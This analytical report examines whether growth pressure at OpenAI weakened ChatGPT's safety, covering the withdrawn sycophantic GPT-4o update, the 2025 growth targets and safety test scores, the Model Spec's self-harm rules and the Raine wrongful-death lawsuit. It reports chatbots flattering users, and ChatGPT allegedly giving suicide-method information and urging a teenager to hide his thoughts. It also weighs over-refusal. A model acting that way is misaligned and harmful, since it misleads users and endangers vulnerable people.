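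The A/B test had a different weakness, which was that it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings OpenAI had just used to train the model. A good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more agreeable. Meta's figures suggest how closely a training signal can match a live test. Across ten earlier versions of its chatbot, the average predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from real users.

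An A/B test also averages over many people and a short period. Someone may enjoy a single compliment but stop believing ChatGPT when it praises everything. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Once everyone had the update, users could compare replies online, which made the pattern easier to see.

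Only the hands-on testing picked up a problem. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the automated tests and the A/B test more weight. That seems right for HH, but always putting the testers' judgment first would be a poor general rule. Staff have their own tastes, and the unease of a few testers would often be a weak reason to reject something that thousands of people liked. The objection to HH deserved more weight because it concerned sycophancy, which the other tests couldn't detect. Someone deciding on the launch could have recognized that those tests would have produced the same good results even if the testers were right.

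### A mistake or a choice?

OpenAI says that it launched the update because of the positive signals from users and that this "was the wrong call". It clearly put a metric ahead of a judgement, but it is less clear that it did so because it wanted growth. OpenAI describes misinterpreting evidence, which is understandable, since a thumbs-down usually does mean that something has gone wrong. No public document shows a manager arguing for HH because it would bring users back more often.

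But the rate at which users returned was a business goal as well as evidence of quality. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. A manager who believes that has little reason to question a rise in the figure, and may not know whether they trust it because it is informative or because they want it to go up. In the model of competing tasks, employees neglect safety because they are rewarded more for growth. Here, the growth figure may also have persuaded people that the product was good.

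OpenAI gave HH up within days even though it had won on daily return. By then HH was attracting public ridicule, so keeping it would also have hurt the company. OpenAI kept GG for its better maths, science and coding, accepting a degree of flattery that its chief executive had publicly criticised. Those gains help users as well as sales, so the decision looks more like an ordinary product trade-off than a pursuit of engagement.

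### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI listed six changes to its process:

1. It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
2. In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before the launch.
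3. It would give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
4. It would improve its automated tests and A/B experiments.
5. It would get better at testing whether models follow the principles in the Model Spec.
6. It would announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Its first promise, to let testers' doubts block a release, would have mattered most in April, because it would have let the Model Behavior team's unease stop the HH version. But the post doesn't say who would make that decision or how strong the doubts would need to be. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI kept these promises than what it promised.

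Days earlier, OpenAI had said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. This could reduce flattery if people tire of it. But Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with a product, can be much harder to predict from a model's responses. And if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by how often people return, the change could increase flattery, since HH did well on daily return.

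### Do people prefer a flattering chatbot?

Later experiments have tested whether users reward sycophancy. In the largest part of the evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants read AI replies to imagined disputes. In a more realistic part, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

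These figures probably overstate the appeal of flattery. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being praised. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the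 others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked regularly to one of the three chatbots and others to none. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and a thumbs-up button would be unlikely to reveal it.

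Users do not always prefer more flattery, however. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Some had help from an ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic, and others from a version instructed to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for that last difference is weak.

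The type of conversation may explain part of the disagreement. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend probably wants support more than someone choosing investments does. The chatbot's initial level of agreeableness also matters. People may prefer a moderately agreeable chatbot to a neutral one and still find extra flattery annoying, which would fit the public reaction to HH. None of these experiments measured whether people went back to a commercial chatbot in their daily lives. The employees' report that HH users returned more often comes closer to measuring this, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

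Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. All the models gave users more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The researchers suggest that companies may already be offering about as much validation as users want. If so, user preferences might discourage another update like HH but would give companies little reason to make their chatbots less flattering.

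## Growth targets after a safer release: ChatGPT from August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model that flattered users less. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the closest documented case of a dated growth goal following a safety change. The order of events suggests commercial pressure on safety, but OpenAI also made some of its largest safety gains during the same months and never released the most controversial feature it announced.

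### August: a statement and a new model

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it judged success more by whether people did what they came to do than by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It still tracked how often people returned, including whether they came back daily. OpenAI saw no conflict between its interests and its users', reasoning that people whom ChatGPT really helped would want to keep subscribing.

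Someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours counts once among the day's active users, the same as someone who asks for a recipe. A company that pursues daily users therefore gains nothing directly from lengthening a heavy user's sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though their heavy use may have been a symptom of existing troubles. Daily use is probably a safer target than time spent, but a company pursuing it still benefits from turning weekly users into daily ones, whatever their reasons for using ChatGPT.

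OpenAI also admitted in the statement that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. GPT-5, released the same month, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models in October found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

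### The larger safety gain came in October

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, after working with more than 170 clinicians. It had built two new tests, one for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version gave acceptable answers in 27.3% of cases on the first test, and the October version in 92.6%. On the second, the share rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

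These figures exaggerate the difference an ordinary user would notice. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found a more moderate improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Any two of these experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

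OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, that came to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

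OpenAI warned that small changes in its methods could shift these numbers a lot. For example, if 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 80% of them will flag 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the rest, that adds another 0.03%. The total would match OpenAI's 0.07%, but over 40% of the people flagged would be false alarms. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might instead be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. But the two figures are hard to compare, because being prone to delusions is much more common than showing signs of them to a chatbot in a particular week.

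### Code Orange

In mid-October, less than two weeks after the update, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its limits. Adults would be allowed to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and a new version would act more like a friend for those who wanted one. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold. Altman compared the approach to R-rated films, which are restricted to adults (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that giving people "a lot of freedom" in how they used AI was an important part of OpenAI's mission, and that the company would still treat users in a mental health crisis differently. Competition may also have played a part. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) notes that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots.

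The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included the 5% increase in daily active users. The Times dates the message only to October, so it is unclear whether Turley sent it before or after Altman's announcement.

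A goal like this doesn't require weaker guardrails. The average number of daily users depends on how many people use ChatGPT each week and on how many days they use it. If 800 million people each used it 3.5 days a week, it would average 400 million users a day. OpenAI could increase that 5% by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting existing users to come about 3.7 days a week. Faster answers or better search might achieve either. A warmer personality might too, and Turley's complaint about the safer version suggests that he was thinking at least partly about the chatbot's manner.

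OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly made a similar connection on a private call with investors. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) reports that she acknowledged a slight fall in time spent on ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced content restrictions in early August. The company planned to loosen them for adults from December. This account is third-hand, because someone on the call leaked the remark to the journalist Alex Heath and TBPN Digest summarised his report. If the account is accurate, Friar was discussing time spent, the measure that OpenAI's August statement had played down. But she was answering a question about stalled growth, and her answer is weaker evidence than an internal target for time spent would be.

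The decline Friar described also began two months before the October update, which brought the largest measured safety gains. That update therefore can't have been what users disliked in August.

### GPT-5.1, code red and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.1, in November and described it as warmer, more conversational and more emotionally aware. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that these traits could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. OpenAI's own tests partly supported this concern. The company's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports scores for the new model and for the August and October versions of GPT-5, and OpenAI published comparable scores for GPT-5.2 in December. The table shows the share of acceptable answers from the "Instant" models, which reply faster than the "Thinking" models.

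| Model | Date | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 15 August | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5, October version | 3 October | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 99.5% | 93.8% |

The scores for the August and October versions differ from those OpenAI published in October, presumably because it had revised the tests. Between October and November, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 was still far safer than the August model. It also improved on several other subjects, including self-harm and hate speech.

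OpenAI itself disclosed the lower scores and called the declines slight. In early A/B tests with real users, GPT-5.1 seemed to do a little better than its predecessor on mental health and a little worse on emotional reliance, but both results were too uncertain to rely on. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI had added the two new tests to its standard safety checks for future models. It launched GPT-5.1 despite the lower scores and hasn't published what score would have stopped the release.

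On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo. Google's Gemini was gaining users quickly, while ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer. Newsday reported that Altman wanted staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. He delayed other projects, including advertising, so OpenAI was giving up some near-term revenue for a better or more popular product. The memo also called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which warned that this could lead to more sycophancy. The worry is reasonable because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on such signals, but a company can also use feedback to find wrong answers and needless refusals.

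OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that the company had declared several code reds before this one to get staff to concentrate on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and had the best mental health score of the four versions. Its emotional reliance score fell slightly in the Instant model but rose from 78.5% to 95.5% in the Thinking model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also notes that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text. OpenAI treated the drop in refusals as a problem and added safeguards around the model to limit it, even though the company was planning to allow erotica for adults.

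Neither GPT-5.1 nor GPT-5.2 is reliable evidence of the growth drive's effects. Ten days was too short for the code red to have much influence on GPT-5.2's training, and GPT-5.1 may already have been far along when Turley sent his message.

### Engagement measures in the research team

Evidence about how OpenAI trained its models would be more direct than release dates. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes reporting by The Information that engagement measures were taking precedence during post-training, when a company tunes a finished model for conversation. OpenAI's research side is supposed to be separate from the rest of the company. The goal was reportedly to get people to log in every day, and some employees objected.

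The Decoder sees the effect in how ChatGPT often ends an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. These suggestions are weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. A suggestion to check a medicine's interactions may be useful, while an offer to turn a finished recipe into a poem probably just prolongs the chat. If OpenAI did prioritise engagement in training, that would be hard to reconcile with its commitment in the Model Spec not to optimise for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

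The same report suggests that the company's focus on growth began before GPT-5. That focus reportedly contributed to the 2024 departure of Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief. Code Orange may therefore have intensified an existing push, which makes it harder to attribute any one change to the October goal.

### What became of the adult mode

OpenAI began limiting erotica partly in response to users' emotional dependence. In 2020, its staff noticed that users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Some users were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

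The change Altman announced would have reversed this policy in December 2025. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users, but Altman had already promised the feature. The planned version would have allowed explicit text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

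In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again without setting a date. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on higher priorities first, including intelligence and personalisation. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

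The council had unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also reports that OpenAI's age checks mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, up to 12 million minors could have gained access.

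OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research before deciding whether to allow adult content in ChatGPT. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that existing restrictions on erotic content remained.

OpenAI kept a limit that it had publicly promised to remove, at a time when it badly wanted more users. This counts against the idea that OpenAI always puts growth first, but it doesn't show that safety concerns alone were enough. Investors had also objected, and the company was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths, so releasing the feature could have been bad for business.

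### The targets OpenAI missed

OpenAI wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* that the company missed this target and had about 900 million in February 2026. Reaching a billion from October's 800 million would have required growth of about 25% in under three months, so the 5% goal for daily users was much more modest. OpenAI hasn't said whether it met the daily-user goal.

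The company also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) attributes these misses to Anthropic's gains in coding and business software. Looser limits on personal conversations would have done little to reverse those gains. Altman and Friar called the Journal's report "ridiculous" in a statement to Reuters. In the passage quoted in Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets*, they deny a disagreement over buying computing power but don't dispute the missed targets. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users without an adult mode.

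### Timing and cause

Turley, in his message to staff, and Friar, in her answer to investors, both reportedly linked the safer product to weaker engagement. Their statements are better evidence than the dates alone because they suggest that OpenAI's leaders believed safety reduced engagement and discussed this while setting growth goals. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) goes further and concludes that growth and engagement were increasingly "winning arguments" at OpenAI. Casey Newton, who wrote the article, discloses that his partner works at Anthropic.

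Newton's conclusion fits GPT-5.1 better than the other updates. The model was warmer and did worse on emotional reliance, as one would expect if OpenAI had traded some safety for appeal. But the October update had made ChatGPT much safer when growth was already flat, and during the code red GPT-5.2 regained the mental health performance that GPT-5.1 had lost. Warmth and safety may also conflict less than Turley's message implied, since a chatbot can be friendly to someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts without confirming that belief.

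Altman said OpenAI could relax the limits because it had dealt with the serious risks. The October test results partly support him, and if he was right, some of the August restrictions were by then making ChatGPT refuse requests it could safely answer. But he announced the change within two weeks of the update, and later that month OpenAI still described its measurements of these rare conversations as uncertain. He may have relied on the model's improvement too soon, even if it was real.

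OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its researchers define the unhealthy kind as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This distinction is sensible, but a count of daily users doesn't measure it. If 20 million more people used ChatGPT each day, the count would be the same whether they were learning Spanish or withdrawing from their friends. To show that its growth was healthy, OpenAI would have to publish rates of emotional reliance among the users it gained.

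OpenAI's internal records could settle much of the question. The full Code Orange memo would show whether the 5% goal came with a condition that safety scores not fall. Training records would show whether the weight on user approval or daily return rose after October. The most useful evidence would be the list of candidates for GPT-5.1, with their A/B results and safety scores. If OpenAI rejected a version that scored better on emotional reliance because fewer people came back to it, the growth goal probably weakened protections for users. If the released version was the safest candidate, or if the safer ones failed for other reasons, such as wrong answers, the timing would look much more like coincidence.

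## Rewriting the rules on self-harm: the Model Spec and the Raine lawsuit

In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accused OpenAI of twice weakening ChatGPT's rules on self-harm to keep users talking. The published rules support only part of this accusation. OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse with one to stay in the conversation, but every edition of the Model Spec has included a strict ban on encouraging self-harm. Whether the change made users less safe depends mostly on how reliably ChatGPT followed the new rules, which no one can determine from their wording.

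### From refusing to staying in the conversation

ChatGPT's original guidelines dated from July 2022, according to Fortune (2023), and told it to decline requests for inappropriate content. The Raines' lawyers quote the line on self-harm in a press summary, *News Alert* (2025): "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" It is unclear how far this instruction applied to someone who described feeling suicidal without asking for anything.

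ChatGPT may have stopped relying on bare refusals early on. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* says the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. But the Raine family's lawyers say the refusal rule was in place from 2022 to 2024.

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The *Model Spec* (2024) made the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm a hard rule. On mental health, the default, which could be overridden, was for the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where relevant, and not "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI noted that it had not yet used the document in that form, though parts of it came from older training guidelines.

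The second edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), came out on 12 February 2025 and kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level of authority. In its example, a user asks about methods, and the model declines, responds kindly and suggests a crisis line. Under the slightly firmer default, the model should now "never" change or quit the conversation.

The biggest change was where the ban appeared. OpenAI now had a category of disallowed content, but it put self-harm in a separate section called "Take extra care in risky situations". The lawyers are right about the headings, but the move didn't allow assistance with self-harm. The same section also bans helping someone build a bomb.

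The new position strengthened the written protection in one respect. Under the 2024 draft, the model was never to refuse to translate, summarise or analyse text that users supplied, "notwithstanding the rules stated above". Read literally, this exception overrode the self-harm ban. The 2025 edition limited the exception to restricted and sensitive content, and self-harm was in neither group.

OpenAI tightened the text again on 27 October 2025. Under the revised *Model Spec* (2025), the model should respond to a credible risk even when the user only hints at it. OpenAI also extended the ban to cover encouraging delusions and mania, added a hard rule against relationships that undermine a user's ties to other people, and kept the instruction never to quit the conversation. The *Model Release Notes* describe later editions in December 2025 and August 2026, with new principles for teenagers but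 no change to the self-harm rule for adults.

### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son's death. That October, their lawyers added the argument about the Model Spec. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI came to see refusals as an interruption that weakened users' dependence on ChatGPT and shortened their time on it. According to the *News Alert*, the amendment changed the family's legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

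The family alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from them. They also allege that after the February rewrite his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

These figures, if accurate, show a boy in rapidly worsening distress, but they can't show that the rewrite caused it. His illness may have driven him to use ChatGPT more, and the model may have changed. The Model Spec often describes behavior that the models don't yet have, so the February text may not have affected the model he used. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew can't explain the figures, because it came out on 24 April, after his death.

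The claim about motive is also unproven. Edelson PC makes its allegations about OpenAI's conduct "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what the plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. To prove it, the lawyers would need internal records connecting the self-harm rules to engagement, such as a message or test result showing that OpenAI counted refusals as lost use.

They also call staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm secondary, but the 2024 text ranks them the other way round. The two instructions also do not contradict each other, since a person can keep listening to someone while refusing to help them hurt themselves. Doing both is probably harder for a model that OpenAI trained heavily on what users like, because it has to keep disagreeing with someone while comforting them.

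The family's case against ChatGPT's behavior looks stronger than its case against the Model Spec. If the exchanges in the complaint are accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly broke OpenAI's written rules over several months. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, where someone who relies on a chatbot for support is most likely to need them.

The family's original lawsuit also alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This would fit the idea that companies guard most carefully against harms that are easy to prove in court. But the same technology may not be right for both, because cutting off a suicidal person might put them in danger, while blocking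 a request for song lyrics endangers nobody.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the family's allegations. In its answer to the court in November 2025, the company argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, the guardrails may still have failed, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and give dangerous answers in between.

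OpenAI also disputes the family's account of its aims. In its August post, it wrote that it does not try to hold people's attention. That claim is hard to reconcile with reports that it later set a target for daily users, although a company can pursue such a target without wanting suicidal people to keep chatting.

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with others alleging that ChatGPT caused suicides and mental health problems. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. The judge paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By late July the number of lawsuits had reached about two dozen, and lawyers for the families expected 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply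 as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last years, so the public may wait that long for evidence about why OpenAI changed its rules.

### Why a flat refusal can also do harm

Someone who confides in a chatbot and is told "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and become less willing to tell anyone else. Anthropic designs Claude to stay supportive when users are distressed, citing evidence from crisis intervention that people need to feel heard, less isolated and better able to manage their emotions. Anthropic also benefits when people keep using Claude, but the clinical argument doesn't depend on that.

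Clinicians can favour both strict limits and continued conversation. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside called for "hard stops" on encouraging harm or romanticising suicide. She also wanted chatbots to teach simple ways to get through a crisis, such as pausing anything dangerous, breathing slowly and reconnecting with another person. Under her advice, the conversation continues in order to get the user through the worst moments and back to other people, a purpose missing from the bare instruction not to quit.

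Much of the case for staying in the conversation comes from crisis work by people. A trained counsellor can notice a change of tone, ask a colleague for advice or send for help, and will eventually end the call. It is less clear that a chatbot available all night for months has the same effect. Bentley (2026) cites studies in which chatbots answered risky requests directly or validated harmful beliefs. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) write that chatbots' ability to detect and handle acute crises is poorly understood. Researchers also do not yet know how often abrupt refusals hurt people.

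### Telling erosion from correction

A simple calculation shows why the same rule can be an improvement for one model and a danger for another. Let *r* be the chance that a flat refusal leaves a distressed person worse off. If the chatbot stays in the conversation, let *s* be that chance when it responds well and *d* when it responds dangerously. If it responds dangerously in a share *f* of conversations, staying is better than refusing when:

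(1 − f)s + fd < r

Rearranging gives:

f < (r − s) / (d − s)

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a refusal leaves 3% of people worse off, a good response 1% and a dangerous response 21%. Continuing the conversation is then better than refusing if the chatbot responds dangerously in fewer than 10% of conversations. If it did so in 5%, 2% of people would end up worse off, and the new rule would correct a mistake. If it did so in 15%, 4% would end up worse off, and the rule would weaken users' protection. Nobody has good estimates of the real percentages.

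Four questions about any loosened rule follow from this. Did the company give a reason, so that others can see which refusals it considered harmful? Did it consult experts, who are best placed to estimate *r*, *s* and *d*? Did it measure the model's failures before and after the change? And did it add another protection that makes failures rarer or less damaging? The table applies these questions to OpenAI's rewrites and includes the October tightening for comparison.

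| Change | Stated reason | Expert advice | Measurement before and after | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: stay in the conversation | Let users feel heard and understood | None named in the text | None published with the text | Hard ban on enabling self-harm; crisis resources |
| February 2025: self-harm outside disallowed content | General: intellectual freedom without arbitrary restrictions | None named in the text | General tests of whether models followed the Spec | Hard ban kept; narrower exception for users' own text |
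| October 2025: indirect signs, delusions and mania | Better support for people in distress | More than 170 clinicians worked on the related model update | 77% to 91% acceptable answers in hard cases | New rule on real-world ties |

The February rewrite was poorly supported by expert advice and measurement. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains it with a general case for intellectual freedom, which offers little guidance on how to treat a suicidal teenager. The company asked its model never to leave such conversations but didn't show that the model could handle long ones safely. It therefore can't point to public evidence that the change was safe, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted more engagement.

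The February text contains one sign of commercial reasoning. OpenAI wrote that developers who imposed overly restrictive rules on their users would be "less competitive in an open market". OpenAI was explaining why it gives other businesses wide freedom to set their own limits, which has no direct connection to self-harm, but the remark shows that the company thought customers might leave over strict rules.

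The October figures come from a test of 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, described in heise's *ChatGPT*. The test compared two versions of GPT-5, so it didn't measure the model Adam used. The newer version still fell short of OpenAI's standard in 9% of the conversations, though some of those answers may have been clumsy rather than dangerous.

### Protections for teenagers after the lawsuit

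OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, within weeks of the lawsuit. The controls let parents block access at set times and alert them if ChatGPT detects that their child is in acute distress. Altman also promised that the company would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*. These alerts bring in someone who can act, which ChatGPT's written rules alone could not do. They could also discourage some teenagers from confiding in ChatGPT, especially those who fear their parents.

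In December, OpenAI added principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals". The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI also decided to give people the teen version whenever it was unsure of their age. This will annoy some paying adults, so it is modest evidence that the company will accept a commercial cost for safety.

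OpenAI later worked on the weakness that matters most in the Raine case, its models' difficulty recognising danger that builds up over a long conversation. In 2026, it reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so the 50% figure alone doesn't show how often the newer model still fails.

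OpenAI launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026, with stronger protections and more controls for parents, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version also offers help with learning, and Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026) contrasts its homework help with the subjects it avoids. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens*. OpenAI also extended its alerts for parents to cover eating disorders, although parents still can't read their children's conversations.

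In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) sees the launch as an admission of guilt. He argues that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less addictive but withholds the safer version from adults because emotional attachment is profitable. He overstates the difference on self-harm. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 was for all users, and Elgan acknowledges that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide and that the teen version is only marginally stricter.

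His argument works better for emotional attachment, since adults can become dependent on a chatbot too. OpenAI could reasonably reply that adults should be free to choose a warmer or more romantic chatbot, and that most of them show no signs of dependence. But if adults should be free to choose, they should also be able to choose the teen settings. Offering them as an option would answer much of Elgan's objection without restricting anyone else.

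OpenAI announced more limits at the end of October 2026, this time on violence. ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that all users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. OpenAI is knowingly accepting some over-refusal, because a student researching an attack for a history essay will face the same limits as someone planning one. The company also promised to report on its work to prevent violence in early 2027.

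ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone else, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening. The rule for mental health conversations is still that ChatGPT should never quit. Ending a chat makes sense when continuing might help someone plan an attack. But a person in crisis can have both suicidal and violent thoughts, and the new safeguard could cut them off when the older rule would have had ChatGPT keep talking to them.

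## Limits loosened and tightened at Meta, xAI and Character.AI

OpenAI's written rules banned encouraging self-harm, even when ChatGPT broke them. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the written rules themselves allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children until August 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI faced similar anger over the limits on its chatbot Grok, which made sexualised images of real people, as did Character.AI, which let children talk at length to invented companions.

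Meta sells advertising. xAI built Grok for Musk's social network X, which also sells subscriptions. Character.AI's product is companionship. All three companies tightened their limits under outside pressure. There is much more evidence about who set the looser limits, and why, at Meta than at the other two.

### What Meta's rules allowed

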